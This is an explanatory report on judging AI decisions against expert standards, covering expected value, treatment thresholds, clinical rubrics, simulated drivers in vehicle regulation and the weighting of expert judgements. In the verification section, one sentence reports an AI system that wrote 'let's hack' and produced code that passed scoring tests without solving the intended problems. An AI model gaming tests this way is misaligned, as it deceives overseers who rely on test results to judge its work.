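# Checking an AI System's Decisions Against What Experts Would Consider Rational

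## What counts as rational action by an expert's standard

An expert standard is what competent people in a field would judge a rational decision, given the information available at the time. People often apply this standard to an AI system that gives advice or acts in a professional field by comparing its decisions with those of humans who already do the work well. For example, a doctor reads the case, looks at what the system chose, and decides whether a competent colleague would have done the same. Medicine has the longest record of such comparisons, going back to the early 1970s.

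The definition hangs on the word "rational", and people use that word in several ways that can give opposite verdicts on the same decision.

### Definitions of a rational agent

In decision theory, an agent (any person or program that makes choices) is rational if it chooses the action with the highest expected value given its evidence. An action's expected value is the average of how good its possible results would be, weighted by how probable each one is.

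*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, which repeats a psychology experiment that Baron and Hershey published in 1988, describes a 55-year-old man who has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of people who have the operation die from it. Without surgery, he can expect 10 more years. Even if the figure of 70 applies only to survivors, surgery gives him a 92% chance of 15 more years, for an average of 13.8. The operation is therefore the better choice on years of life alone, and dying from it would not change that.

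Judging an agent's action "given its evidence" means excusing the agent for not knowing facts that nobody could have known, but not for missing facts it could easily have found out, because gathering information is itself an action with an expected value. A doctor who prescribes penicillin to a patient without asking about allergies has chosen badly, even if penicillin was the best drug given what she knew about him.

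AI researchers have not settled on this definition or any other. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, surveyed the field and found no unified account of what a rational agent is. They describe four targets that the computer scientist Stuart Russell distinguished:

- Perfect rationality: the agent maximises expected value with every action.
- Calculative rationality: the agent would eventually arrive at the best choice, but possibly too late to use it.
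- Bounded rationality: the agent takes the first option that is good enough.
- Bounded optimality: the agent does at least as well as any other agent could with the same computing resources.

Perfect rationality is unattainable in practice because choosing takes computation, and computation takes time. Russell and Subramanian (1995) write that perfectly rational agents "do not exist for non-trivial environments". Human experts have the same limitation. A doctor on a night shift has minutes to choose an antibiotic, so a program that took until the following afternoon to identify the ideal one would be of little use to her.

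Medicine also has competing definitions of rationality, and the choice between them has practical consequences. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and Dale (2017), in *Rational decision making in medicine*, argue that a decision can be rational under one theory and irrational under another. One of their examples covers 456 recommendations from World Health Organization guideline panels, in which about 55% of the strong recommendations rested on evidence of low or very low quality. This looks irrational by the principles of evidence-based medicine, under which the strength of a recommendation should follow the strength of the evidence. However, the panels may have had other reasons that would be rational under a different theory. Djulbegovic and colleagues conclude that one has to choose a theory that suits the clinical situation before judging whether a decision is appropriate.

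Expected value is still the most useful starting point. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi adopt it after reviewing the alternatives, and Djulbegovic and colleagues describe its formal version, expected utility theory, as the only theory yet found that satisfies every mathematical axiom of rational choice. "Utility" means how good a result is, but the theory doesn't specify whose measure of "good" to use. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi point out that developers train language models to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), while users judge the answers as they would judge a person's. A model can therefore do well on its training objective and still give answers that users consider poor. Developers now add much more training beyond prediction, but the gap can reappear wherever the training objective and the user's interest differ. Under an expert standard, the values that count are those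 of the patient or client, as a competent professional would weigh them.

### Right, coherent or endorsed

Someone who calls a decision rational may mean that it turned out right, that it was coherent, or that experts would endorse it.

Whether a decision turns out right depends partly on luck. An agent is coherent if its beliefs and choices are consistent with each other. If it prefers surgery to drugs and drugs to waiting, it should prefer surgery to waiting. If it treats one patient, it should also treat another who differs only in being more likely to have the disease. Anyone can check for coherence without knowing the field, but the check catches only some faults. For example, a physician who believed that all fevers come from bad air could reason consistently from that belief and still harm his patients.

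An expert standard defines rational action as action that experts would endorse. Their endorsement draws on knowledge of the field, which coherence lacks, and it does not depend on luck in a single case. The experts should judge the action by its expected value, meaning whether it was the best bet given the evidence and the values of the person it affects. A system held to this standard inherits the experts' mistakes, so a later section covers how to check the experts themselves.

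### When a good decision ends badly

The developers of MYCIN, a 1970s Stanford program that recommended antibiotics for patients with serious infections, had to choose between these meanings early on. They put the program through three formal trials, and any such trial needs a "gold standard", a generally accepted correct answer to compare with. For a new blood test for liver disease, the gold standard might be a biopsy. According to *The Problem of Evaluation* (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984), the gold standard for a program like MYCIN could be either what eventually proves to be the correct answer or what a human expert says is correct when given the same information.

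Buchanan and Shortliffe chose not to judge MYCIN against facts that emerged later, although that standard looks more objective than expert judgment. In their example, the program recommends drugs that cover four bacteria that might be causing the infection. The laboratory then isolates a fifth, a rare one that even the experts on the case had not expected. It is hard to say in what sense the program was wrong, since nothing in the evidence pointed to the fifth bacterium and a specialist with the same chart would have made the same recommendation. Marking the program down would also create a bad incentive, because a program that prescribed every available antibiotic would have covered the rare bacterium and scored higher.

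A patient's recovery is a poor guide to whether a single decision was rational. Patients who receive the best available care still die of overwhelming infections, and some improve on the wrong antibiotic. So the MYCIN team counted the program as correct if it agreed with the experts, even when both turned out to be wrong.

Judging decisions by expert opinion rather than by later facts would excuse mistakes in some fields. A mathematical proof, for example, is valid or invalid whatever experts think, and their agreement is only a substitute for checking it. Later facts are also much more informative across many cases than in one. If one patient turns out to have an unlikely disease, that is little evidence against the doctor who thought it unlikely. But if a tenth of her patients have diseases that she put at one in a thousand, her estimates are bad. The case for using expert judgement as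 the standard is strongest for single decisions under uncertainty, such as those MYCIN made.

Luck can still affect expert judgments, because experts who know how a case ended judge the decision partly by its outcome. *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?* reports a June 2023 experiment at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, in which 62 supervisors of trainee general practitioners scored diagnostic decisions in six short case descriptions with ambiguous diagnoses. Each description came in two versions that differed only in the last sentence, which gave a good or a bad outcome. On a scale of 1 to 10, where 5 or below meant insufficient, the decisions averaged 6.26 when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly. A full point is a large effect for one sentence about an outcome the trainee could not have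 known, and it brought the average close to a failing mark. Experts can apply an expert standard properly only if they see exactly the information that was available to the decision-maker at the time.

### The decision threshold

Medical experts seldom know for certain what is wrong with a patient, so much of their skill lies in knowing how sure they need to be before acting. In 1975, Pauker and Kassirer published a formula for this threshold in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* credits their paper with bringing the threshold idea into medicine.

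Take a patient who may have a bacterial infection, and let p be the probability that she does. The doctor can treat or not treat, and the patient is either infected or not, which makes four possible results. *The threshold model revisited* labels their values U1 (treated and infected), U2 (treated, not infected), U3 (untreated and infected) and U4 (untreated, not infected). The expected values of the two actions are:

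Treat: p × U1 + (1 − p) × U2

Do not treat: p × U3 + (1 − p) × U4

Treating is the better choice when the top line is larger than the bottom one. Rearranged, that condition is:

p × (U1 − U3) > (1 − p) × (U4 − U2)

The difference U1 − U3 is what an infected patient gains from treatment; call it the benefit, B. The difference U4 − U2 is what an uninfected patient loses by having treatment she did not need; call it the harm, H. The rule becomes p × B > (1 − p) × H, and solving for p gives:

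Treat if p > H / (H + B)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, the probability above which acting has a higher expected value than not acting. Suppose the benefit of treating an infected patient is nine times the harm of treating an uninfected one, so B = 9 and H = 1. The threshold is then 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.10. At a probability of 10%, the expected benefit is 0.10 × 9 = 0.9 and the expected harm is 0.90 × 1 = 0.9, so the doctor has no reason to prefer either course. At 30%, the expected benefit is 2.7 and the expected harm is 0.7, so she should treat. At 5%, the expected benefit is 0.45 and the expected harm is 0.95, so she should not treat.

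Only the ratio of B to H matters, so we don't need a unit for measuring health. Djulbegovic and colleagues cite an estimate that treating suspected tuberculosis does about 36 times as much good as harm, which puts the threshold at 1/37, a little under 3%. A doctor who treats for tuberculosis while thinking it very unlikely may therefore be acting rationally. By contrast, according to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine through intuitive weighing*, doctors want near certainty before starting chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion because the treatment is so toxic. The same reasoning applies outside medicine. Braking for a shape that turns out to be a shadow causes only a jolt, so a driver should brake even at a very low probability that the shape is a pedestrian.

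The formula simplifies the decision by assuming that the only options are to treat or not to treat, with no further test available. In its classic form, it also assumes that the four values do not depend on p. Few doctors calculate it. *How do physicians decide to treat* describes them as relying largely on intuition both to judge how likely the disease is and to weigh the benefits of treatment against its harms.

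The probability p is a matter of fact, or at least of evidence about a fact, so a better test or a larger study can improve the estimate. A doctor who puts it at 40% when 2% of such patients are infected has made an error. H and B are matters of value, because even after research establishes how often a drug cures and how often it causes a rash or a kidney injury, somebody still has to decide how many rashes are worth one cure.

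Two women can agree on the benefits and harms of breast screening and make different choices without either being mistaken. According to Djulbegovic and colleagues, for every 1,000 women over 50 screened annually for ten years, mammograms prevent one death from breast cancer but lead to 50 to 200 false alarms and 2 to 10 unnecessary breast removals.

When an AI system and an expert disagree, their recommendations alone therefore don't show why. Suppose the system recommends antibiotics for a patient and a specialist does not. Both might estimate a 15% probability of infection, but the specialist worries more about drug resistance and sets H at 3 instead of 1. Her threshold is then 3 / (3 + 9), or 25%, against the system's 10%. Or they might share the 10% threshold, but she puts the probability at 5%. The recorded answers, "treat" and "do not treat", are the same in both cases. Evidence can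 show whose probability estimate is nearer the truth, but not which threshold is right. The people to consult about the threshold are patients and whoever is responsible for the hospital's policy on antibiotics.

### Verification and validation

A system may fail to meet a written expert standard, or the standard itself may be bad. Engineers use "verification" for checking whether a system meets its specification, the written description of how it should behave, and "validation" for checking whether the specification meets the needs of users, developers or society. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, uses the terms this way for AI.

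Suppose a hospital's specification tells an AI system to recommend antibiotics whenever the probability of infection is above 10%. Testers run a thousand cases and the system follows the rule in all of them, so it passes verification. But if resistant bacteria are spreading on the wards and the threshold should have been 25%, every patient whose probability of infection is between 10% and 25% has received the wrong recommendation, even though the system did exactly as specified. More test cases of the same kind would not reveal this error, because they only check whether the system follows the rule. A hospital could also set the right threshold and then buy a system that ignores it. Checking a system against an expert standard therefore requires checking both that the threshold is right and that the system follows it.

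The *Singapore Consensus* describes a real case in which an AI system found weaknesses in how its programming work was scored, wrote "let's hack", and produced solutions that passed the tests without solving the intended problems.

Verification is the more mechanical of the two jobs, but it is rarely complete. *Verification and Validation and Artificial Intelligence* (Menzies and Pecheur, 2004) describes Remote Agent, the software that NASA put in control of the Deep Space One probe in 1999. It had been through a year of testing, with about 610 documented tests before launch. It froze in flight because two processes had a timing conflict that had not occurred in any of those tests. According to Menzies and Pecheur, the general problem is that an AI program can meet far more situations than any set of tests will cover.

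Software cannot do all of the checking either. Menzies and Pecheur report that automatic tools searched for suspicious patterns in five expert systems, which, like MYCIN, were built from written rules. The tools flagged 73 rules with repeated conditions, of which 14 were real errors, and 75 gaps where no rule applied, of which 33 were real errors. The rest were harmless, and a person had to distinguish them from the errors.

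That dependence on people grows when the specification calls for judgement. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026 to describe how the company's Claude models should behave, sets a few fixed limits and otherwise lists considerations for the model to weigh. Its stated reason is that we trust experienced senior professionals to use judgement "rather than following rigid checklists". A tester can check a 10% threshold with a spreadsheet, but checking whether a system weighed its considerations as a good professional would requires such a professional, or a written account of what one would look for.

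## Ways to write the expert standard down

Asking an expert to review every decision is slow, and developers may change a system several times before she has finished. Recording her judgement once and reusing it is faster. People have recorded it as numbers that rate how bad each kind of mistake is, as a list of things a good answer contains, or as a simulated person whose performance the system has to match.

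### Numbers for how bad each mistake is

The decision threshold is H / (H + B), where H is the harm of treating a patient who does not need treatment and B is the benefit of treating one who does. An expert can supply these values through a procedure called the standard gamble, or name the threshold directly.

The standard gamble comes from the expected utility theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s. An interviewer describes a state of health, such as living with permanent kidney damage, and asks the expert whether she would rather live in that state for certain or take a gamble that gives her full health with probability q and immediate death with probability 1 − q. Most people would take the gamble if q were 0.9999 and refuse it if q were 0.1. The interviewer moves q up and down until she has no preference. If death has a utility of 0 and full health a utility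 of 1, the gamble has an expected utility of q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0, which is q. She finds the kidney damage as good as the gamble, so the kidney damage also has a utility of q.

Suppose an infection specialist does this for the four possible results of giving or withholding antibiotics, and arrives at these utilities:

| | Infected | Not infected |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Not treated | 0.88 | 1.00 |

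The benefit B is 0.97 − 0.88 = 0.09, and the harm H is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01. The threshold is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.09), or 10%.

This result is fragile because H is a small difference between two numbers close to 1. If the specialist had given unneeded treatment a utility of 0.98, H would have doubled and the threshold would have risen to 0.02 / 0.11, or about 18%. Few people have a firm sense of whether they would accept a 1% or a 2% risk of death to avoid a drug's side effects. Some refuse to accept any risk of death to avoid something as minor as a rash. The method then gives the rash a utility of exactly 1, the same as full health. This makes both H and the threshold zero, so everybody with any chance of being infected would be treated.

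Some interviewers ask about time instead of risk. If a person is indifferent between ten years with kidney damage and nine years in full health, living with the damage has a utility of 0.9. The two methods often give different numbers for the same state, partly because many people dislike gambling with their lives. Patients can answer both kinds of question without medical training, which is useful when the values should be their own.

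A direct threshold question does need a clinician. The interviewer asks how likely an infection would have to be before she would start antibiotics, and the ratio of harm to benefit follows from her answer. If the threshold t equals H / (H + B), then H / B equals t / (1 − t). Here are the ratios for three experts who give different answers:

| Expert would treat at | H / B | Harm to benefit |
|---|---|---|
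| 0.05 | 0.05 / 0.95 | 1:19 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 / 0.90 | 1:9 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 / 0.80 | 1:4 |

The expert with the 5% threshold is willing to give unneeded antibiotics to 19 people to treat one who is infected, while the expert with the 20% threshold will accept only four. Telling doctors the ratio their threshold implies is a useful check, because some may change their answer when they hear it.

The three experts also agree on some cases, even though their numbers differ. None would treat a patient with a 3% chance of infection, and all would treat one with a 30% chance. A tester can therefore mark a system wrong for treating at 3% without deciding which expert is right. At 12%, two experts would treat and the third would not, so the tester can't mark either choice wrong without taking sides.

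Most of what an expert knows is missing from these numbers. A threshold doesn't help anyone estimate the probability of infection, which is often the harder part of the job. It also applies only to the options the interviewer thought of, so if the doctor could wait a day and repeat the blood test, the interviewer has to ask new questions. A direct answer also leaves out the expert's reasons. A doctor who names 5% may be thinking of the patient's risk of dying or of her own risk of a complaint. Developers can avoid the interview by inferring the weights from her past decisions, but those decisions reflect the same mix of motives.

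### Rules and rubrics

An expert can also write down what to do in words. In *Position: The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, Rane (2024) borrows the legal distinction between rules and standards. A ban on driving above 25 miles per hour is a rule because it is specific and applies in all circumstances. A ban on driving at excessive speed in bad weather is a standard. It fits more situations, but somebody has to decide what counts as excessive.

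A medical rule that covers every patient is often wrong for some of them. "List all current medications" makes sense for a new patient but is unnecessary when the list is already in the chart. A rubric for a single case avoids this problem because its author knows which patient it is for. OpenAI's HealthBench uses such rubrics for conversations about health, and *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) uses them for the notes that doctors keep on their patients.

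They tested Hyperscribe, a program from Canvas Medical that listens to a consultation and updates the patient's electronic record. They assembled 823 cases, of which 736 came from real consultations with 168 patients. The other 87 were synthetic and covered situations that the real ones rarely included, such as serious mental illness. Each case had a transcript, with a median length of 419 words, and the patient's history. Most also included the note as it stood when the recording began.

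Twenty clinicians wrote the rubrics. Two of them worked on each case independently, in these steps:

1. The clinician read the transcript and the patient's history.
2. She compared three to five notes that Hyperscribe had produced for the case under different settings, and picked the best and the worst.
3. She wrote criteria, each starting with the words "Reward for", and gave each one a whole-number weight for its clinical importance. She could start from a blank page or edit a draft. Every rubric had to include one criterion about completeness and one about not repeating what the chart already contained. The median rubric had five criteria.
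4. A language model scored the best and worst notes against the rubric three times each. The rubric passed only if the lowest score for the best note was above the highest score for the worst note.

A note's score is the percentage of the available points it earns. Suppose a rubric has three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and a note fully meets the first, half meets the second and misses the third. It earns 5 + 1.5 + 0 = 6.5 points out of 10, or 65%.

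All the weights are positive, so nothing in a note can subtract points. If Hyperscribe records everything it should but also invents a drug allergy, its score falls only if a criterion gives points for leaving out invented facts. A clinician writing such a rubric has to anticipate the likely errors and include criteria that give points for avoiding them.

Only 3,060 of the 5,797 rubrics passed the test in step 4, and Shah and colleagues selected 1,646 of those, two for each case. On the selected rubrics, the median gap between the best and worst notes was 82.9%. This gap is less impressive because a rubric had to separate the two notes to pass, and the clinician had both in front of her when she wrote it. A tougher test would be to have her rank notes she had not yet seen and compare her order with the rubric's. Shah and colleagues compared the rubrics with each other instead.

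#### What the rubrics cost and how well they agreed

The clinicians spent 919 hours over five months, or 17.7 minutes for each rubric that passed. In a survey afterwards, they reported a median of 18 minutes per case, with a range of 5 to 30. At $100 an hour, each rubric cost about $29.50 and the whole exercise about $92,000.

In return, the team could test new versions of Hyperscribe without going back to the clinicians. They scored seven versions, for roughly $3,600 each in computing, and the median score rose from 84% to about 95%. Nearly all of the rise came in a single step, when the developers switched to newer underlying models. Rewriting the prompts and restructuring the data had made almost no difference.

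How a rubric ranked notes depended a good deal on which clinician wrote it. Shah and colleagues took ten notes for each case, ranked them by each rubric's scores, and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. This is the share of note pairs that two rubrics put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. On the first four versions of Hyperscribe, the median tau between two clinicians' rubrics was between 0.47 and 0.57. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.5 means that the rubrics agree on the order of three pairs out of four.

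OpenAI's o3 model also wrote one rubric for each case from the same material. All 823 cost about $14, or 2 cents each, and they did not have to pass the test in step 4. The median agreement, by version of Hyperscribe, was:

| | Two clinicians | Clinician and o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions 1 to 4 | 0.47 to 0.57 | 0.34 to 0.44 |
| Versions 5 to 7 | 0.38 to 0.43 | 0.42 to 0.46 |

On the later versions, a rubric from o3 agreed with a clinician's rubric at least as well as a second clinician's did, largely because the clinicians' rubrics agreed less with each other than before. As the notes improved, their scores bunched up near 100%, and ranking ten nearly perfect notes is close to arbitrary. Shah and colleagues call this "ceiling compression". They argue that it can't be the whole explanation, because it should also have lowered o3's agreement with the clinicians, which instead held steady or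 rose. They attribute the rest to improvement in the model's rubrics.

Those rubrics probably did not improve. The model wrote only one per case, so the same 823 rubrics seem to have scored all seven versions, and only the notes changed. A more cautious reading is that o3's rubrics are about as good as a second clinician's at ranking notes that are mostly good, and worse when quality varies widely. But a tester most needs a reliable ranking when some of the notes are bad. Shah and colleagues also caution that two rubrics can rank notes identically while giving credit for different things.

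#### Decisions that were hard to encode

*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians consistently had particular trouble writing criteria for treatment plans, including medication changes, follow-up appointments and orders for scans. One clinician said the rubrics "tended to be very generic", mostly for treatment plans. The clinicians also found it hard to write criteria that kept a doctor's anecdotes about her own life separate from the patient's history, or that captured a patient's emotions. When the best and worst notes were nearly the same, some clinicians felt they were inventing a difference to satisfy the scoring test.

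The trouble with treatment plans is discouraging for anyone who wants to use rubrics to check decisions, because the doctor's decision appears in the plan. This study used rubrics for an easier task, which was only to check whether the note faithfully recorded the consultation. A rubric for the decision itself would have to specify which plans were reasonable, and there is often more than one. Canvas Medical paid for the study and employs several of its authors, and the study tested only the company's own product.

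Doctors who used Hyperscribe with real patients noticed problems that the rubrics had missed. Shah and colleagues reviewed 107 of the doctors' comments and found complaints about the controls, such as having to resume a paused recording before stopping it. Some doctors thought the notes were too close to a transcript, while others found them too short. The developers concluded that there is no universally correct level of detail and let each doctor set her own. A fixed rubric can't adjust to each doctor, so it may mark a note down for not matching the rubric author's preference, even if the doctor using the system doesn't share it.

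Experts can also edit rubrics instead of writing them. In *MedDialogRubrics*, Gong, Fang and colleagues (2026) had language models use clinical guidelines to draft the questions a competent doctor ought to ask in a consultation. Three experts voted on each question and could suggest changes, and the question stayed if at least two voted to keep it. This method produced more than 60,000 criteria for 5,200 invented patients, which would have taken the Canvas Medical clinicians years to write. It also covers what the doctor should find out before deciding, which a threshold leaves out. The drawback is that the experts mostly react to the models' suggestions, so they may not notice a question the models left out.

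### A simulated competent driver

Because nobody can write a rubric for every situation on a motorway, a regulator can instead describe a competent driver precisely enough to calculate what that driver would have done, and then require an automated car to do at least as well.

The competent driver is a long-standing legal standard. Courts often decide whether someone was negligent by asking what a reasonable person would have done in the same circumstances. Rane points out that the reasonable person is not the average person, who sometimes texts while driving. British law judges human drivers against a "careful and competent" driver, according to the government's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*.

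*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) expresses this standard in numbers. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer and brake a car on roads where pedestrians and cyclists are prohibited, at up to 130 km/h in the version that took effect in January 2023. These systems must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. To help decide which collisions are preventable, the regulation describes two simulated drivers. If a simulated competent and careful driver would have avoided a collision, the automated car should have avoided it too.

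The simpler of the two can only brake. When another car cuts in front of it, this is what happens:

1. The simulated driver notices the other car once its centre is more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane. Cars normally wander by up to that much.
2. It spends 0.4 seconds judging the risk. The cut-in counts as dangerous if the cars would collide in less than 2 seconds at their present speeds.
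3. Another 0.75 seconds pass before it starts to brake.
4. The braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared, which is hard braking.

Suppose the automated car is closing on the other car at 10 m/s (36 km/h), and the other car holds its speed. A rough calculation uses only the 0.75-second delay and full braking:

Distance closed during the delay: 10 × 0.75 = 7.5 m

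Distance closed while braking: 10² / (2 × 7.6) = 6.6 m

Together, these distances come to about 14 m. The gradual build-up of the brakes adds nearly 3 m, and the 0.4 seconds spent judging the risk add another 4 m, for a total of about 21 m. If the other car is 23 m ahead when it starts to leave its lane, the simulated driver avoids it with 2 m to spare, so an automated car that hits it has failed. At 15 m, the collision counts as unpreventable, although the rough figure of 14 m would have made it just preventable.

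The regulation anticipates that automated systems will be able to avoid some collisions that a human could not. The simulated driver therefore sets a minimum, and a system that reacts in a tenth of a second should beat it easily in a simple cut-in.

It is harder to establish whether the simulated drivers behave like competent people. Researchers have replayed 38 real cut-in near-crashes with the regulation's two models in place of the human driver. The models behaved rather differently from the people, and one of them generally braked later. Good drivers avoid many emergencies by leaving a longer gap or easing off when a car in the next lane starts to drift. The brake-only model does nothing until it detects danger and then brakes as hard as it can, while the other model can brake earlier and more gently, in proportion to the risk.

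#### The British standard

Britain has so far described the driver it uses as a standard in words. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles, which ministers will use when deciding whether to allow a self-driving vehicle on the road. The principles must aim for vehicles that are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for roads that are safer than they would be without the vehicles.

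The Department for Transport's draft in *Automated vehicles* (June 2026) sets the standard at the legal minimum, equivalent to a careful and competent driver, and lists ten principles. Most describe behaviour, such as predicting and responding to hazards, adapting to the weather, and interacting safely with vulnerable road users.

The department had asked the public what careful and competent driving means, but no clear definition emerged. It considered a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, but decided against one partly because the first British fleets will be too small to produce statistically meaningful results. Crash figures would also arrive too late, since ministers have to approve a vehicle before it has driven enough to have a record. And human crash rates differ between types of road, which makes it hard to choose a rate to compare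 against.

The Dutch vehicle authority has a more concrete definition. According to *Automated vehicles*, it counts a driver as careful and competent if he drives well enough to enter the national training programme for driving examiners. This is practical because a tester could find such people and watch them drive.

The British standard is not yet final. The consultation ran until 9 September 2026, according to *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026). The department now has to analyse the responses, and Parliament has to approve the finished statement. BIBA (2026), which represents insurance brokers, expects the government to put it before Parliament in 2027.

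Some of the responses concern how precise the wording is. In *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, the technology trade association techUK supports a standard based on behaviour but asks for further guidance on what the principles mean in practice. The law firm Stewarts objects to the instruction to be "considerate around" pedestrians, children and other vulnerable people. In *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport And Centre For Connected And Autonomous*, Clinch and Chamberlayne argue that this sounds weaker than the careful and competent driving the Act requires.

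#### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, compares its cars with a more demanding simulated driver called NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict"), which is never drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Its reaction time varies, whereas the UN regulation uses a fixed 0.75 seconds. Waymo's researchers fitted it to people's reactions in recorded traffic conflicts, so it responds quickly to an obvious danger and more slowly to one that becomes clear only gradually. In tests Waymo published in 2022, using a small set of reconstructed fatal crashes from Arizona, the simulated driver avoided 62.5% of the collisions and Waymo's system avoided 75%.

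Waymo's better-known results come from real roads. *Automated vehicles* cites the company's peer-reviewed research, which covers 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver up to January 2025. That research found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had. A separate analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries.

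These figures are strong evidence that the cars are safer than the average driver, but weaker evidence about how they compare with a careful and competent driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or texting. A car could have far fewer crashes than that average and still make mistakes that a sober, attentive person would not. The Department for Transport reads the evidence the same way, and adds that it comes from one company in another country.

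### Comparing the three forms

The three forms differ most in what happens when a case comes up that nobody had in mind.

| | Cost to write | Unforeseen cases | Ease of audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicited weights | A few questions per expert for each type of decision | Cover new patients, but not new options | One number to check, with the reasons hidden |
| Rubrics | About 18 minutes of a clinician's time per rubric | Cover only the cases that have one | Easy to read individually, slow to check in bulk |
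| Simulated driver | High at first, then almost nothing per case | Covers any variation on the situations it models | Anyone can repeat the calculation |

A threshold of 10% applies to every patient who might have the infection, including patients unlike any the experts have seen. If the stakes change, as they do when resistant bacteria spread, the threshold will no longer be right, but the system will keep using it to make confident recommendations until somebody notices.

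Rubrics cover the fewest cases. The 1,646 rubrics for Hyperscribe cover 823 consultations, so the developers have to assume that a system that did well on those will do well on the next. Cheap rubrics from a language model would extend the coverage, but they agreed least with the clinicians when the notes were of uneven quality, as notes from an unusual case are likely to be.

The UN regulation's simulated driver can handle any combination of speed and distance, including combinations never tried on a test track. But it covers only three situations, in which another car cuts in, moves out of the lane or brakes suddenly, so it doesn't cover a mattress lying in the road, for example. For conditions it doesn't specify, the regulation's original text, in the copy held by the legal database Lexploria, uses a standard written in words. It requires the system to reduce the risk at least as well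 as a competent and careful human driver could.

Words like "considerate" cover every situation, but they are hard to audit. An engineer who thinks 0.75 seconds is too slow for a competent driver can change it to 0.6 and see the distance in the cut-in example fall from 21 m to 19.5 m. Nobody can do a similar calculation for "considerate", so two auditors who disagree about whether a car was considerate to a cyclist will have to ask people who drive well.

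## Choosing the experts and combining their judgements

A written standard records the opinions of particular people. Canvas Medical's clinicians often ranked the same notes differently, and one infection specialist may treat at a 5% chance of infection while another waits for 20%. Anyone setting a standard therefore has to decide who counts as an expert and what to do when the experts disagree.

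### Credentials, reputation and track record

Testers often pick experts by their credentials, which are easy to check. In *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Dental Expertise in Diagnosing Periapical Pathosis*, a test of ChatGPT-5 on dental X-rays, three board-certified radiologists with over ten years' experience supplied the correct answers. They read the images separately, discussed any disagreements, and took a majority vote if they still disagreed. The study gives no measure of how reliable their readings were, on the grounds that the final answers were a consensus. That is a weak reason, because it matters whether the three disagreed about a few images or about half of them, and their separate readings would have shown this.

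A certificate shows that a person reached a certain level in training, but not how well she does the task in the test. In *Expert Elicitation*, Colson and Cooke (2018) review the evidence on peer ratings and warn against relying on them, even though colleagues know each other's work. Across six panels, the experts' ratings of each other correlated with years of experience and publication record, but not with how well they answered test questions. Weighting experts by their scientific citations can also give very inaccurate results.

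The remaining option is to test the experts. The Dutch vehicle authority does something like this when it defines a competent driver as one who drives well enough to train as an examiner. Credentials still help in drawing up a shortlist, since it isn't feasible to test every doctor in the country.

### Cooke's classical model

The best-known way to test experts is the classical model, which the risk analyst Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed in 1988. Each expert answers the target questions, which are the ones the analyst needs help with, and a set of seed questions from the same field. The analyst knows the answers to the seed questions, or soon will, but the expert does not. Unpublished hospital figures are a good source of seed questions.

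The expert answers each question with three numbers: a low one that she thinks has a 5% chance of being above the truth, a middle one with a 50% chance, and a high one with a 95% chance. If she judges her own uncertainty well, about 5% of the true answers will fall below her low number, 45% between the low and the middle, 45% between the middle and the high, and 5% above the high. The model measures how far her results depart from these shares:

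D = 2M × the sum of s × ln(s / p) over the four intervals

Here M is the number of seed questions, s is the share of true answers that fell in an interval, and p is the share that should have fallen in it. Her calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by chance. The analyst reads this probability from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

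An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so the model also gives her an information score for being specific. On a question about a percentage, low, middle and high answers of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, while 40, 50 and 60 score about 1.1. Her weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if her calibration score is below a cutoff.

Suppose three experts answer ten seed questions. The second column counts the true answers in each interval, from lowest to highest:

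| Expert | True answers | Calibration | Typical range | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 30 to 70 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 52% |
| B | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 | 40 to 60 | 1.1 | 0.43 | 48% |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 45 to 55 | 1.8 | 0.004 | 0 |

Six of the ten true answers fell outside Expert C's ranges, although she sounds the most precise. Her D is 20 × (0.6 × ln 6 + 0.4 × ln 0.444), or 15.0. A well-calibrated expert would get a D at least that high with a probability of about 0.002. This is below the cutoff of 0.05, so Expert C gets no weight.

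Suppose the target question is what share of patients with certain symptoms have a bacterial infection. The three experts' answers imply chances of 40%, 20% and 90% that the share is above a quarter. The plain average is 50%. The weighted average, which gives the third expert no weight, is 0.52 × 40 + 0.48 × 20, or about 30%.

The difference between A's and B's calibration scores means little. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, describe two experts with these same scores who gave identical answers, except that four of the lower scorer's middle numbers were exactly right. The method counts an exact hit as falling in the lower interval, so these four answers lowered her score. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 seed questions for a typical one-day workshop, and treat calibration scores as a rough guide.

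#### Evidence for and against weighting

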